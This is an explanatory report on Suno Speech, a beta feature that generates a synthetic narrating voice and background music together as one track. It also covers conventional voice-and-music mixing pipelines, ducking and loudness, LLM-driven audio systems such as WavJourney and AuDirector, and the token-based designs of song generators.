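# Suno Speech: generating a spoken voice and its background music as one track

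## What is Suno Speech, and what was released on October 1, 2026?

Suno Speech ("Speech" in this report) is a feature of Suno, an online service that makes songs with artificial intelligence. A user types a text, or only an idea for one, and describes a voice and a style of music. Speech returns a single audio track in which a synthetic voice speaks the words over original background music. Suno released the feature to the public as a beta, or unfinished version, on October 1, 2026.

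### Suno and its song generator

Mikey Shulman, Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg founded Suno, which has its headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All four had worked at Kensho, an AI company for financial data that S&P Global acquired, and by December 2023 they had spent about 18 months on their music app, according to Axios' *Gen AI music app Suno comes out of stealth* (2023). Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies, reports that they first planned to use AI to navigate and analyze music libraries, but changed course after becoming obsessed with an after-hours project that generated music. In June 2026, Suno raised money at a valuation of $5.4 billion, as Reuters reported in *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026).

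Suno's main product turns a written description into a finished song. The description can cover genre, instruments and style of voice, according to *Making Music*, a set of Suno help pages. In a January 2026 Newsday report from the Cambridge office, Shulman and a research scientist built a track from a handful of words: Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute. Users can also paste in their own lyrics. In *Voices*, Suno's guide to making songs with one's own recorded voice, the steps are to paste the lyrics, add a few style words such as "country ballad", enter a title and click a button. Suno then generates two songs.

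### Text-to-speech, prosody, mix and stem

Text-to-speech software turns written text into a spoken voice. A typical example is part of Firefly, Adobe's collection of generative tools. Adobe's *Generate speech from text* describes how the user pastes in text or uploads a file, picks a model, and adjusts the accent, language, speed and pitch. The result is a voiceover, and anyone who wants music under it has to find or make that separately.

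Prosody is the rhythm, stress, pitch and pauses of a speaking voice. It accounts for much of the difference between reading words out and telling a story. "The bear was not asleep" can frighten a child if the reader slows down and stresses "not", but at an even pace it merely states a fact. Adobe gives its users direct control over pauses. Adobe's *Add pauses to the speech text* describes how users place the cursor at a point in the text, add a pause there and set its length.

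Suno worked on spoken voices before its songs were widely known. In April 2023, eight months before Axios reported on its music app, Suno released Bark, an open-source text-to-speech and audio model. According to Suno's GitHub page, Bark tries to match the tone, pitch, emotion and prosody of a chosen preset voice, and also attempts to preserve music and background noise. By default, it works well with only about 13 seconds of spoken text, so anything longer takes extra steps. Suno has not linked Bark to Speech, and Bark is better evidence of the company's experience with voices than of how Speech works.

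The remaining two terms, mix and stem, come from the recording studio. A mix is a single recording that combines several sounds, such as a narrator and a piano in a bedtime story. A stem is one component of a mix, such as the voice alone or the music alone. Someone who has the separate stems can later turn down the piano without making the narrator quieter, whereas the volume control on a mix changes both.

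Software can also separate a mix into stems. Suno's *What's New*, the company's running list of product changes, describes several versions of a Suno tool that does this for songs. One version extracts a chosen instrument or voice and returns two stems, one with that sound and one with everything else. Another automatically splits a song into 12 categories.

### The release

Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, announced Speech on the company's blog in *Introducing Speech (beta)* (2026). He wrote that Suno had spent the past month testing it with a small group of users and was now opening the beta to everyone. He did not say how large the group was, who was in it or what its members reported. The post describes Speech as a new audio model and the first to generate voice and music together as one track. It does not connect Speech with v6, the family of music models that Suno had launched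 three weeks earlier with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe (Axios, *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026).

Speech works on mobile and on the web, according to its entry in Suno's list of changes (the "release note" from here on). It is almost certainly open to free accounts, though the evidence is indirect. Brody said "everyone", and Suno mentions no restriction, as it often does when a feature is reserved for its paid plans, Pro and Premier. For example, its browser-based music workstation, Studio 2.0, is for Premier subscribers. Paying users also get the full v6 model and a more experimental version, while free users get the smaller v6-mini. However, Suno doesn't describe Speech as "available on all plans", a phrase it adds to some other features. Digimuziek's *Suno Speech* (2026), a post on a Dutch blog about streaming and AI music, also describes the beta as open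 to all users, but it relies on other press reports and so adds little independent evidence.

The launch fell on the second day of Screentime, Bloomberg's annual media and entertainment conference, which ran in Los Angeles on September 30 and October 1. Bloomberg Media, in *Ben Affleck, Donna Langley, Tarek Mansour, Ted Sarandos, Mikey Shulman, Matt Belloni* (2026), had announced Shulman as a confirmed speaker in May. The news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) included some of Shulman's remarks about the new feature in a Telugu-language report on October 2. Shulman said that people can write their own poems and add background music, and that the aim is for Suno to become the destination for every kind of "creative entertainment", the company's name for making things for the enjoyment of making them.

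Andhrajyothy does not name the occasion on which Shulman spoke. Digimuziek lists a Bloomberg report of October 1 among its sources. Judging by that report, the dates and the speaker list, he likely spoke at Screentime or in an interview around it.

The first news reports did not all agree on what the feature was. Gouin-Peyrot's *Le générateur de musique par IA Suno ne s'arrête plus au son* (2026), published by the French technology site Clubic, covered the release under a headline announcing that Suno can now sing, though Suno's songs already included singing. *Suno incorpora la generación de voz a su plataforma de música* (2026), from the Spanish news agency Europa Press, more accurately describes AI-generated narration.

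### Making a bedtime story

The first example in Suno's release note is a bedtime story over soft piano. A parent who wants to make one opens Suno, because Speech is part of the existing service and has no separate app.

The parent starts by typing what Brody describes as "an idea, a poem or something you've written". If the parent has already written the story, Speech can read it aloud. If the parent types only an idea, such as a fox that cannot fall asleep, Suno's software has to write the story before the narrator can speak it. Brody does not explain how the software does this, or whether the parent can read and correct the story before hearing it. For some time, Suno has offered a similar tool for songs, a model named ReMi that generates lyrics.

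The user then describes the voice and the music. For the fox story, this might be a low, unhurried voice with a Scottish accent and a quiet, slow solo piano (an illustration, not a prompt that Suno recommends). The user can specify the accent, speed, pitch and music in a sentence or two of ordinary language, whereas Adobe's tool has separate controls for accent, speed and pitch. Digimuziek says that users choose a voice and a musical style, which could mean that the screen offers ready-made options, but Brody mentions only describing them.

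The parent gets back a single track with the narrator and piano already fitted to each other. The parent doesn't have to find a piano piece, trim it to the length of the story, or set its volume under the voice. Suno says the model creates the speech and its soundtrack together, "in one take". According to Suno's guide to recorded voices, each song request returns two results, but neither Brody nor the release note gives a number for Speech.

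Suno's staff seem to have used the feature mainly for fun and at home. Brody mentions friends' text messages turned into overproduced dramatic readings, as well as meditations, poems, pep talks and bedtime stories for employees' children. The release note also lists hype speeches over stadium drums and grocery lists in the style of ASMR, a genre of whispering and soft, close-up sounds that some listeners find relaxing. Digimuziek suggests a few more practical uses, such as podcast introductions and personal greetings.

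Brody writes that staff also gave "ordinary voice notes" epic scores, which is ambiguous. Speech may have added an orchestra to a person's own recording and kept the original voice, which would mean that it accepts audio as well as text. Or staff may have typed out the words of the voice note for a synthetic voice to read, which would require only text. The second reading is safer because the instructions in the same post mention only typing.

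### Length, languages, credits, voices and editing

Brody's post and the release note are short, and neither gives limits for Speech. The release note links to a how-to guide, where limits would normally appear. What follows therefore covers the two announcements and uses Suno's rules for songs as a comparison, though those rules may or may not apply to Speech.

Length is probably the limit that matters most for stories and meditations. Suno's previous model, v5.5, has a duration slider for people making songs on the web. Neither announcement mentions a slider for Speech or a minimum or maximum track length. A pep talk may need a minute, but a bedtime story can easily run to ten, and it is unclear from the launch post whether Speech will produce that much in one go.

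Brody's only hint about languages is a remark about British accents. The one outside test comes from Digimuziek, whose author, Hans, tried a Dutch text, called the result a "drama" and linked to the track. The bottom of his post still contains a note from a chatbot, telling him that it had not been able to try Speech itself and that the article would be stronger if he tested it and added a Dutch example. Most likely, Hans took the advice, added the test and forgot to delete the note. His test of one text suggests that Dutch users should keep their expectations low, but it doesn't show how Speech handles other languages.

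Suno uses credits to meter what its users generate. It sometimes says whether a new feature uses them. Songs made through its new chatbot connection do, while Hooks, its short music videos, do not. Suno does not say how many credits a Speech track uses, so although a free account appears to give access to Speech, the announcements do not show how many tracks its owner can make.

Since March 2026, Suno's Voices feature has let people record their own voice once and use it on any song. They have to tick a box confirming that they have the rights to the voice. Suno describes Voices as a tool for songs, and neither announcement of Speech mentions it, though a parent in a hotel room might well want to narrate the fox story in their own voice.

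Suno also has not stated in either announcement that its editing tools work on Speech tracks. With v6, a paying user can change a single word of a song's lyrics and leave the rest intact, and the stem tool can separate a singer from the band. If these tools do not work on Speech tracks, a parent who wanted to fix a mispronounced name in a story would have to generate the whole track again, and the new narrator or piano part might not resemble the one they liked.

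### The faults Suno admits

Brody stresses that the release is still a beta and jokes about two faults. British accents occasionally "wander off to Australia and back", and dramatic pauses may be overly dramatic. Gouin-Peyrot took this as the company's own mixed verdict on quality.

Listeners expect a narrator to keep one accent, and a change partway through can sound as if a different person has taken over. This would be a nuisance in a meditation, but it may even improve an overdramatic reading of a friend's texts. Brody's "occasionally" is the only indication of how often the accent changes.

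Overlong pauses are a fault of prosody, and here Speech differs more sharply from ordinary text-to-speech. An Adobe user can set the length of a pause by hand. Brody mentions no such control in Speech, so the obvious remedy is to reword the description or try again. Shortening a pause in the finished track would presumably be harder than in a voice-only recording, because the piano may well be playing through it and a cut would then remove part of the music.

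By early December 2026, Suno had added seven newer entries to its changelog, none about changes to Speech. They cover albums, shared workspaces, the iOS app, a daily song challenge, two rounds of improvements to Studio, and the connection that lets people make songs from Claude or ChatGPT. One of the Studio improvements is somewhat relevant to spoken audio because it makes clips without a regular rhythm easier to work with, though Suno's example is unaccompanied singing.

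## How is a synthetic voice usually combined with music?

Usually, one tool makes the synthetic voice, another supplies the music, and a person or program mixes the two. Television producers mix music with human narration in much the same way, so some of the best evidence on how loud the music should be comes from broadcasting rather than AI research.

### The steps of a pipeline

The first step is to prepare the script. Text-to-speech models base much of their prosody on wording and punctuation, so a script that reads well on paper may need changes before it sounds natural. According to Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*, a guide to the company's synthetic voices, a comma signals a short pause and an ellipsis a longer, more deliberate one. Users can also spell a name in phonetic symbols and set the pace from a quarter of normal speed to double. Adobe suggests splitting a long script into shorter sections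 if the voice starts to sound unnatural.

The model then generates the voice, and nobody knows exactly how long the narration is until it has done so. Chirp 3 voices accept tags for pauses, but the length of each pause depends on the context, and the tag sometimes has no effect. Adobe's tool lets users set pauses of 0.25 to 3 seconds by hand. These are more predictable, but the words around them can still run faster or slower than the user expected.

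The user then picks a music track from a library or asks a music model for a new one, and in both cases has to decide on its mood and length. A music model given only the words "slow solo piano" has no information about the narrator's pace or the sentence in which the fox falls asleep.

Someone then has to align the two in time. For a simple recording, it may be enough to start both at once and fade the music out at the end. If the music should change at a particular word, the mixer needs to know when the narrator says it. *BackgroundMellow* (Jamulkar and Hazra, 2026) describes a system that adds music and sound effects to stories. It first estimates the time of a word by dividing the word's position in the text by the reading speed. Once the narration exists, speech recognition software replaces these estimates with the actual time of every word. In one example, a shadow lunges from a closet.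 The sound effect plays on the word "lunged", but the tense strings start several seconds earlier, because the system has learned from about 100 film trailers that music tends to start before the action.

The fifth step is ducking, which means lowering the music automatically while someone speaks. Apart from the size of the drop, it has four settings. *Attack* is how long the music takes to fall, and *shift* is how far ahead of the voice the fall begins. *Hold* is how long the music stays low after the voice stops, so that it doesn't rise in every short gap. *Release* is how long the music takes to rise again.

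Torcoli, Freke-Morin and colleagues (2019), in *Preferred Levels for Background Ducking to Produce Esthetically Pleasing Audio for TV*, measured how much louder the voice was than the music in 12 British, German and French documentaries. When a narrator spoke over music, the difference was mostly 10 to 15 loudness units. (Turning a sound up by one decibel raises it by one loudness unit.) They then played short clips to 22 listeners and used the results to recommend a difference of at least 10 units. Tastes varied widely, and ordinary listeners wanted a difference about 4 units larger than that preferred by audio experts, who usually do the mixing. The listeners were mostly young and had no known hearing loss, so 10 units is probably too little for an older audience.

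The last step is to set the loudness of the whole recording. Broadcasters measure this in LUFS, a scale that approximates how loud a sound seems to a listener. Its values are normally negative, and −16 is louder than −20. Torcoli, Halimeh and colleagues explain in *Speech Loudness in Broadcasting and Streaming* (2024) that the usual recommendations center on applying one constant volume change to the entire soundtrack. This evens out the differences between programs, but it can't make a narrator easier to hear over the music because it changes the volume of both equally.

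### A 40-second example

Suppose a parent has written an 85-word story about the fox, split into passages of 30, 30 and 25 words, with a three-second pause after each of the first two. At 2.5 words per second, the words take 34 seconds and the pauses add six, so the narration lasts 40 seconds.

The parent sets the narrator and the piano to the same loudness, −20 LUFS, and then sets the ducking software to lower the piano by 12 decibels while the narrator speaks. A cut of 12 decibels multiplies the amplitude of a sound wave by 10^(−12/20), or about 0.25, so a piano note that peaked at 0.4 now peaks at 0.1. The voice is now 12 loudness units above the piano, within the range found in the documentaries. The gap is 12 units only because the two files started out equally loud. If the piano had been 5 units louder than the narrator, the same cut would have left a gap of 7.

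For the timing, the parent copies the faster of two settings from the 2019 listening test, with 0.2 seconds each for attack, shift and release, and no hold:

| Time in seconds | Narrator | Piano |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | First passage | Lowered by 12 decibels |
| 12 to 12.2 | Silent | Rising |
| 12.2 to 14.8 | Silent | Full level |
| 14.8 to 15 | Silent | Falling |
| 15 to 27 | Second passage | Lowered by 12 decibels |
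| 27 to 30 | Silent | Rises, stays at full level for 2.6 seconds, falls |
| 30 to 40 | Third passage | Lowered by 12 decibels |

The slower setting in the same test had a hold of 1.5 seconds and half a second for everything else. At this setting, the piano would stay low until 13.5 seconds, reach its full level at 14 and start to fall again at 14.5, which is hardly worth doing. If the pauses were only two seconds long, it would not rise at all. The parent therefore has to choose the pause length and the ducking speed to suit each other, even though one is set in the text-to-speech tool and the other in the mixing software.

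Suppose the voice is a little slower than planned, at 2.3 words per second, so the narration lasts 43 seconds instead of 40. If the parent has already prepared the music from the estimate, the piano swells a second before the narrator reaches the first pause and two seconds before the second. The music then stops three seconds before the story ends. Ducking that responds to the actual voice would correct the swells, but the music would still be too short. This is a good reason to generate the voice first.

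Even when the timing is correct, the voice and music can clash in ways that changing the volume won't fix. The first pause may fall in the middle of a piano phrase, or on a cheerful chord just after the fox has got lost. The speech model doesn't receive the piano recording, so it can't slow down a sentence to fit the music, and the music model doesn't receive the narration, so it can't follow the voice. The parent can shift the music by a second or two, generate another track or accept the mismatch.

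The finished mix measures about −20 LUFS. If the parent wants −16, the software raises everything by 4 decibels. The narrator is then at −16 and the lowered piano at −28, still 12 decibels apart.

### What Adobe Firefly leaves to the user

In August 2026, Adobe made Firefly's audio tools generally available. Generate Speech, Generate Music and Generate Sound Effects each run on a different Adobe model, though users can instead choose a speech model from the AI audio company ElevenLabs. All three tools are in one service, but users still have to combine the separate audio clips to make a narrated story.

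Adobe describes Generate Music as a tool for making instrumental background tracks, and much of its automation relies on video. According to Adobe's *Generate music for videos*, the user uploads a video and receives a suggested prompt that covers things like style, energy and tempo. Adobe's *Generate soundtrack for an uploaded video* states that the music is as long as the video by default and that the user chooses among four variations. A parent with only a voice recording can still write a prompt, but would presumably have to check the length of the narration and set the length of the music themselves.

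The voice and the music then have to go into an editor. Engadget's *Adobe's Firefly can now use AI to generate soundtracks, speech and video* describes Firefly's editor, which runs in a web browser and lets users arrange clips on several tracks. Adobe's video-editing program Premiere Pro can also do the ducking. Adobe explains that the user labels one clip as dialogue and the other as music, chooses the size of the drop and the length of the fades, and clicks a button. The program then marks the points where the music's volume should change. The parent doesn't have to draw the volume curve by hand, but still has to choose the track, decide where it starts and judge whether it suits the story.

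### Pipelines run by a language model

Since 2023, researchers have tried using a language model to make these decisions. *WavJourney* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. A user types an idea for a story, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turns it into a list of sounds. Each entry gives the type of sound, its volume, and either the words to speak or a description of the music or effect. An ordinary computer program then reads the list and calls a separate model for each type of sound, with Suno's Bark generating the speech.

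WavJourney generates the speech first, measures it, and then requests background music of the right length. In a sample script, a newsreader speaks at −15 LUFS over music at −30 LUFS. Each sound has one fixed volume, so there is no ducking, which would lower the music while the newsreader speaks and raise it when the newsreader stops for breath.

Liu and colleagues tested WavJourney on 50 story titles, such as one about colonists on Mars who find alien artifacts. At least ten online raters scored each recording from 1 to 5. WavJourney averaged 3.28 for how engaging the stories were and 3.04 for emotional resonance. AudioGen and AudioLDM, two models that generate a whole scene from one description, scored between 2.09 and 2.23 on the same questions, but they were weak comparisons because their speech was often unintelligible. The raters did not score the balance between voice and music.

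Podcasts need more talk than WavJourney usually generates. *PodAgent* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2025) splits the writing between several copies of GPT-4. One prepares questions as the host, others answer as guests, and another turns the answers into a conversation. The system then picks a voice for each speaker from a library of 222 English voices. Six listeners judged 40 podcast segments and found 87.4% of the voices right for their roles. For music and effects, Xiao and colleagues largely reused WavJourney's method and did not test it separately. They acknowledge that both the music and its placement could be better. In *PodEval* (2025), a set of tests for generated podcasts, PodAgent scored well on balance and harmony between speech and music, though below the best podcasts made by people.

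Newer systems check their own work. In the one that Ren, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AuDirector*, built, a second model scores each clip and sends weak ones back for another attempt. Their comparison is more informative than the earlier ones because WavJourney, PodAgent and AuDirector all used the same language model and the same sound generators. Any differences should therefore come mainly from how each system plans and assembles the recording. Ten listeners gave these average scores out of 5:

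| System | Music and effects fit the text | Emotion in the voices | Overall appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavJourney | 3.30 | 3.10 | 3.41 |
| PodAgent | 3.60 | 3.60 | 4.04 |
| AuDirector | 3.74 | 4.17 | 4.01 |

AuDirector clearly leads in emotion, which its planner specifies line by line. It leads PodAgent by only 0.14 in the fit of music and effects, which is weak evidence of a real difference because each score has a reported margin of around half a point.

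*Audio-Oscar* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further with the mixing. The system also makes the speech first, because its length is hard to predict, and builds the timeline around the measured durations. A planning model then sets volume curves, echo and other effects for individual sounds. After the first mix, another model reviews the complete recording, with voice and music together, for problems such as abrupt transitions or a background that covers the voice, and can trigger a remix. The remix can only change the volume and similar settings. It does not replace the piano part with one that suits the narrator better.

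Given written scene descriptions, Audio-Oscar produced 84% of the required sounds and met 83% of the timing requirements. WavJourney, running on the same language model, scored 72% and 76%. An AI model did this scoring, but ten people who listened to 20 samples also preferred Audio-Oscar. The scenes included dialogue, songs and sound effects, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well it would handle one narrator and a piano. The extra checks also make Audio-Oscar slower: it took between 156 and 330 seconds per recording, depending on the language model, while WavJourney took 96.

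### The advantages of separate parts

A pipeline gives the user close control over the words. The parent supplies the text, listens to the voice alone, and can correct a mispronounced name before adding music. The narrator can also stay the same across stories, because text-to-speech services offer named voices that the user can reuse. For several characters, Duan and colleagues generate a short reference recording of each voice to keep the speakers consistent.

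The parent also has the stems from the start and can replace one without changing the other. If the narrator gets the fox's name wrong, the parent regenerates that sentence and keeps the piano. If the new sentence is half a second longer, software can recalculate the ducking in moments. Some of the automated systems accept such corrections in ordinary language. Ren and colleagues gave AuDirector 200 instructions, such as a request to lower the background music, and it made the right change to its script 90% of the time. It did best on volume (96%) and worst on inserting or deleting sounds (84%). It regenerates only the parts affected by an instruction.

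Separate stems also make the balance easier to measure, because software can compare the loudness of the voice directly with that of the music. If only the mix exists, a common method is to measure the passages in which someone speaks, but these also contain music, so the method overestimates the loudness of the voice. Torcoli and colleagues found that the error is largest when the voice is less than 5 units above the background, which is when a listener is likely to struggle. They get a good estimate by using AI to separate the voice from the mix before measuring it, a step that a pipeline that keeps its stems doesn't need.

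Joint generation, in which one model produces voice and music together, reduces this control. Duan and colleagues point out that audio is much harder to edit later when a model produces it already mixed. Pipelines can still supply training data for such models. *AudioChat* (2026) had a language model call separate speech and sound models to create audio stories, then trained a single model on those stories.

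## How can one model generate voice and music together?

A model can learn to generate voice and music together from recordings that contain both. Software converts each recording into a sequence of numbers, and the model learns to produce similar sequences from a script and a description. Several published song generators work roughly like this. Suno has not published the design of Speech, so those generators and Suno's older work are the best guides to how it might work.

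### What Suno has disclosed

Suno's two announcements each contain one sentence about how Speech is designed. Brody calls it "the first audio model that generates voice and music together as one cohesive track". The words "model" and "together", along with the release note's "in one take", amount to a claim that a single model makes both sounds at the same time. The phrase "one cohesive track" adds little support, since a pipeline also ends in one track. Suno does not state what kind of model it is, how large it is, or whether the voice ever exists apart from the music.

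The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *业界首个：AI音乐制作平台Suno推出Speech语音生成功能* (2026) that Speech is "end-to-end" and does not use the traditional method of making the voice first and adding background music afterward. The site introduces this claim with a word that means roughly "it is understood that". In machine learning, "end-to-end" usually means that one trained system handles every step from input to output. Neither of Suno's announcements uses the term.

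Shulman said in an early 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space that Suno tries to work with audio "as end to end as we can do it". He was explaining why the company avoids building rules about music or language into its models. The interview took place more than two years before Speech came out, so it only weakly supports the description in IT之家.

In Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, an interview given between the releases of v5.5 and v6, Shulman explains how Suno makes a song when a user types only an idea. Language models write the lyrics and expand a phrase such as "'90s hip hop" into more detailed musical cues. The audio model then turns the lyrics and cues into sound, so even Suno's songs are not strictly end-to-end. If Speech works the same way, it starts generating voice and music together only once there is a script.

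In the same interview, Shulman says the song models have no built-in division between vocals and instruments because Suno models everything as sound. He argues that any musical knowledge the developers build in limits the model. For example, a model restricted to the 12 notes of Western music could never produce the notes in between. A model with no built-in division between vocals and instruments might need only suitable training to put a narrator over a piano. But this is an inference from the song models, and Speech may not be based on them.

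### Neural codecs and audio tokens

Digital sound is a list of measurements, or samples, of a sound wave. At 48,000 samples per second, the rate Shulman mentions, a three-minute song has 8.64 million samples, or twice that in stereo, so a model that predicted them one at a time would need millions of steps. Suno's founders at first thought that generating good music would take about a hundred times more computing power than they could expect to have. Shulman says they were wrong because they found ways to compress audio very efficiently.

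The usual tool for this is a neural codec, a trained program with two parts. The encoder cuts the sound into short frames and replaces each frame with a few whole numbers called audio tokens. The decoder turns the tokens back into sound. A model can then predict audio tokens much as a language model predicts words.

Meta's EnCodec is a good example because Suno used it in Bark, its open-source model of 2023. Coqui's *Bark*, a page of documentation for a speech toolkit, lists the settings. The audio has 24,000 samples per second, and EnCodec divides it into 75 frames per second, so each frame covers 320 samples, or about 13 thousandths of a second. Eight tokens describe each frame. The arithmetic for 30 seconds is:

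- samples: 24,000 × 30 = 720,000
- tokens: 75 × 8 × 30 = 18,000

The sequence is therefore 40 times shorter. The 40-second fox story from the pipeline example would take 24,000 tokens.

Each token is a choice from a codebook, a numbered list of 1,024 patterns that the codec learned during training. The first token gives the closest pattern in the first codebook. This is only a rough match, so the second token gives the pattern closest to what the first one missed, and so on through all eight codebooks. The codec stores only 8,192 patterns, but they can combine in 1,024^8 ways, or about 10^24.

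The early tokens matter most, since the later ones only correct them. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) built *SongGen*, a song generator whose codec also has eight codebooks. They began training with 75% of the weight on the first three codebooks and 25% on the other five, then evened out the weights so that the model could learn finer detail.

A codec encodes a narrator, a piano and the two together in the same way. A frame with a spoken syllable over a chord gets eight tokens, and so does a frame of silence. But the codec needs training on every type of sound it has to reproduce. *YuE* (2025) describes an open song generator from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and a research group called MAP. The generator's codec was trained on 200,000 hours of audio, with equal amounts of music and speech and a small share of sound effects.

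Suno seems to have had similar aims. In 2024, Shulman told Latent Space that turning audio into tokens was the biggest part of the company's "secret sauce", though he said its method was at least similar to open-source ones. He wanted to be able to reproduce all audio, and gave speech, background music and vocals as examples. Suno was therefore working on tokens for both speech and background music more than two years before it released Speech.

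### Predicting tokens in order, or removing noise

Once sound has become tokens, a model can generate it in order. This is autoregression, and it rests on a simple formula. If x1, x2, x3 and so on are the tokens of a recording, then the probability of the whole sequence is

p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × p(x3 | x1, x2) × …

where the vertical bar means "given". At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. YuE's software draws only from the 50 likeliest tokens at most, which prevents wild choices but still lets the same prompt produce different songs.

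Generating 600 tokens for each second of audio, one at a time, would be slow. SongGen predicts one token from each of its eight codebooks at every step. Each codebook runs one step behind the one before it, so a correction always comes after the token it corrects. Its codec uses 50 frames per second, so a second of song takes about 50 steps instead of 400.

Every token becomes part of the input for later ones, so a small slip can grow. If a British narrator produces one Australian vowel, an Australian sentence becomes a little more likely. This could explain the wandering accents that Brody jokes about, but those accents are poor evidence of how Speech is designed, because a voice can drift for other reasons.

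A diffusion model instead learns to remove random noise that software has added to recordings in varying amounts. To generate a new clip, it starts with pure noise and cleans it up in steps, each of which covers the whole clip. It can also work with continuous values, which avoids the rounding that comes with a fixed list of patterns. However, *LeVo* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computation required rises sharply as clips get longer.

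Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno chose autoregression over diffusion for its songs. Most music generators at the time produced clips of 10 or 12 seconds. Suno wanted whole songs that told a story, and it accepted worse sound to get them. Shulman admitted that competitors' audio was much crisper and that one second was enough to recognize a Suno song. Autoregression also suits streaming, because playback can begin before the track is complete. In 2024 he said Suno kept its models small partly because they had to generate music at least as fast as people listened to it.

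The same reasoning applies to a bedtime story, which depends more on length and order than on crisp sound. So autoregression is the better guess for Speech, though Suno could have changed its methods since. Speech could also use both autoregression and diffusion. LeVo, a song generator from Tencent and several universities, uses a language model to choose the tokens and a diffusion model to turn them into sound.

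### Bark, stage by stage

Bark is the best-documented design that Suno has released, though it is useful here only as history and as a worked example.

Suno's *Bark*, the model card published with the software, describes three models that run one after another. All three are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each comes in a version with 80 million parameters and one with 300 million, which is tiny compared with today's large language models. Suppose that Bark has to read the first passage of the fox story, which has 30 words and lasts 12 seconds:

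| Stage | Input | Output | New tokens for 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text | Semantic tokens | About 600 |
| 2 | Semantic tokens | Two EnCodec tokens per frame | 1,800 |
| 3 | Two EnCodec tokens per frame | All eight EnCodec tokens per frame | 5,400 |

The semantic tokens from stage 1 describe the content of the sound, such as which syllable comes next, and less of its exact texture. There are about 50 per second, each chosen from 10,000 possibilities. This keeps the sequence short while the model generates the content, with 600 tokens for a passage that has 7,200 when finished.

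Stage 2 turns this outline into a rough version of the sound, working in order like stage 1. Stage 3 adds the six missing tokens in every frame. Because the rough version already exists, stage 3 can use tokens before and after the gap it is filling. EnCodec's decoder then converts all 7,200 tokens into a sound wave.

The design also helps explain why Bark works best with about 13 seconds of speech at a time. Coqui lists a context window (the number of tokens a model can process at once) of 1,024. At 50 semantic tokens per second, that is about 20 seconds of speech, and the text presumably takes up some of the window. The full 40-second story would need several runs.

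Older text-to-speech software commonly began by converting text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The word "fox" has four: f, o, k and s. Bark skips this step. Shulman argued in 2024 that phonemes work well in the short term but limit a model to the sounds they can express. It is hard to write a laugh in phonemes and impossible to write a piano chord.

Bark can produce music as well as speech. According to the project's GitHub page, Suno's *Bark* (2023), the model in principle makes no distinction between the two. Users can request music with a tag in square brackets, or put musical note symbols around words to have Bark sing them. Bark outputs everything as one stream of EnCodec tokens, with no separate music track.

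Generating voice and music with one model makes the output harder to control. Suno warns that Bark can depart from the script in unexpected ways, and it sometimes sings text that the user meant it to speak. Someone making a joke recording may enjoy that, but a parent will not want a narrator who skips an important sentence of a story. A product like Speech has to generate music as freely as Bark does and still read every word.

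### One stream of tokens or two

The simplest approach is to encode the finished mix as a single stream of tokens and train the model to predict it. The voice and the music cannot fall out of sync because the same tokens encode both, and the sequence stays short. Judging by Shulman's remarks, Suno's song models probably work this way.

The words tend to become harder to understand, however, and the codec does some of the damage before the model generates anything. YuE's developers turned 1,000 songs into tokens and back into sound, then ran speech recognition software on the original and reconstructed versions. They compared the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the text. It rose most for metal, less for pop and least for hip-hop. It rose less when they encoded only the vocals than when they encoded the full mix.

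A soft piano under a narrator probably does much less harm than a metal band, particularly if the model has learned to keep the music much quieter than the voice. A hype speech over stadium drums is a harder case.

Training can make matters worse. As Liu and colleagues explain in the SongGen paper, accompaniment is usually louder and steadier than a voice, which changes pitch quickly and also carries the words. The model can reduce its average error more easily by improving the accompaniment, so it tends to neglect the singer. Their remedy was to give it an extra task during training. As well as the tokens of the mix, it had to predict the tokens of the isolated voice, and its total error became

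error on the mix + λ × error on the voice

where λ sets how much the voice counts. Once training is over, the extra part of the model has done its job. SongGen then generates only the mix, but with clearer words.

YuE instead uses two streams, in which each frame has one token for the voice (v) and one for the accompaniment (a):

v1, a1, v2, a2, v3, a3, …

The model predicts each voice token from all the tokens before it, then predicts the accompaniment token from those same tokens plus the new voice token. The voice and accompaniment can therefore adjust to each other fifty times a second. A smaller model then fills in the remaining seven codebooks, much like the later stages of Bark.

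The main drawback of alternating between voice and accompaniment tokens is that it doubles the length of the sequence. During YuE's early training, the model could take in 8,192 tokens at once, enough for 163 seconds of a mixed recording but only 81 seconds with two streams. SongGen also tried predicting the voice and the accompaniment in the same step, which avoids the longer sequence, but alternating gave better results.

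Training a model with two streams also requires stems, which are separate recordings of the voice and the accompaniment, but most recordings exist only as a mix. Both teams used software to separate the two, so their models learned any mistakes it made. A model with two streams can also output the voice and the music as separate stems.

LeVo combines the two approaches. A language model predicts tokens for the mix, which serve as a plan for the melody, rhythm and tempo. A smaller model, which Lei and colleagues add in a later stage of training, then uses the language model's internal state to predict separate voice and accompaniment tokens. It runs a few steps behind the language model, so it can use a little of the plan for what comes next. The decoder makes the sound from only the separate tokens.

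Lei and colleagues designed LeVo this way because they believe that systems such as YuE lose harmony by predicting the two streams independently. YuE's streams are not fully independent, since its accompaniment depends on the voice in every frame. Still, a plan for the whole mix may make it easier to keep the voice and accompaniment together over a long passage.

| Design | What it predicts for each frame | Main drawback |
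|---|---|---|
| SongGen, mixed | Tokens for the mix | No separate stems |
| SongGen, two streams | Tokens for the voice and the accompaniment | Longer sequence, or weaker results if predicted in the same step |
| YuE | One voice token, then one accompaniment token, with detail added later | Sequence twice as long |
| LeVo | Tokens for the mix, then for the voice and the accompaniment | A second model and more stages of training |

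These are all song generators, and a singer has to match the key and the beat. A narrator doesn't have to, and can pause almost anywhere. This probably makes some mismatches between the voice and the music less noticeable, but it also gives the model fewer clues about where the music should change.

YuE offers some evidence on how close the two tasks are, because its developers mixed ordinary speech into the training data. Without it, the model did not follow the lyrics properly, but too much made it drift toward speech and become what they called a "rap machine", so they had to find a balance that suited singing. A developer who wanted a narrator might use a larger share of speech, although there is no sign that Suno built Speech this way.

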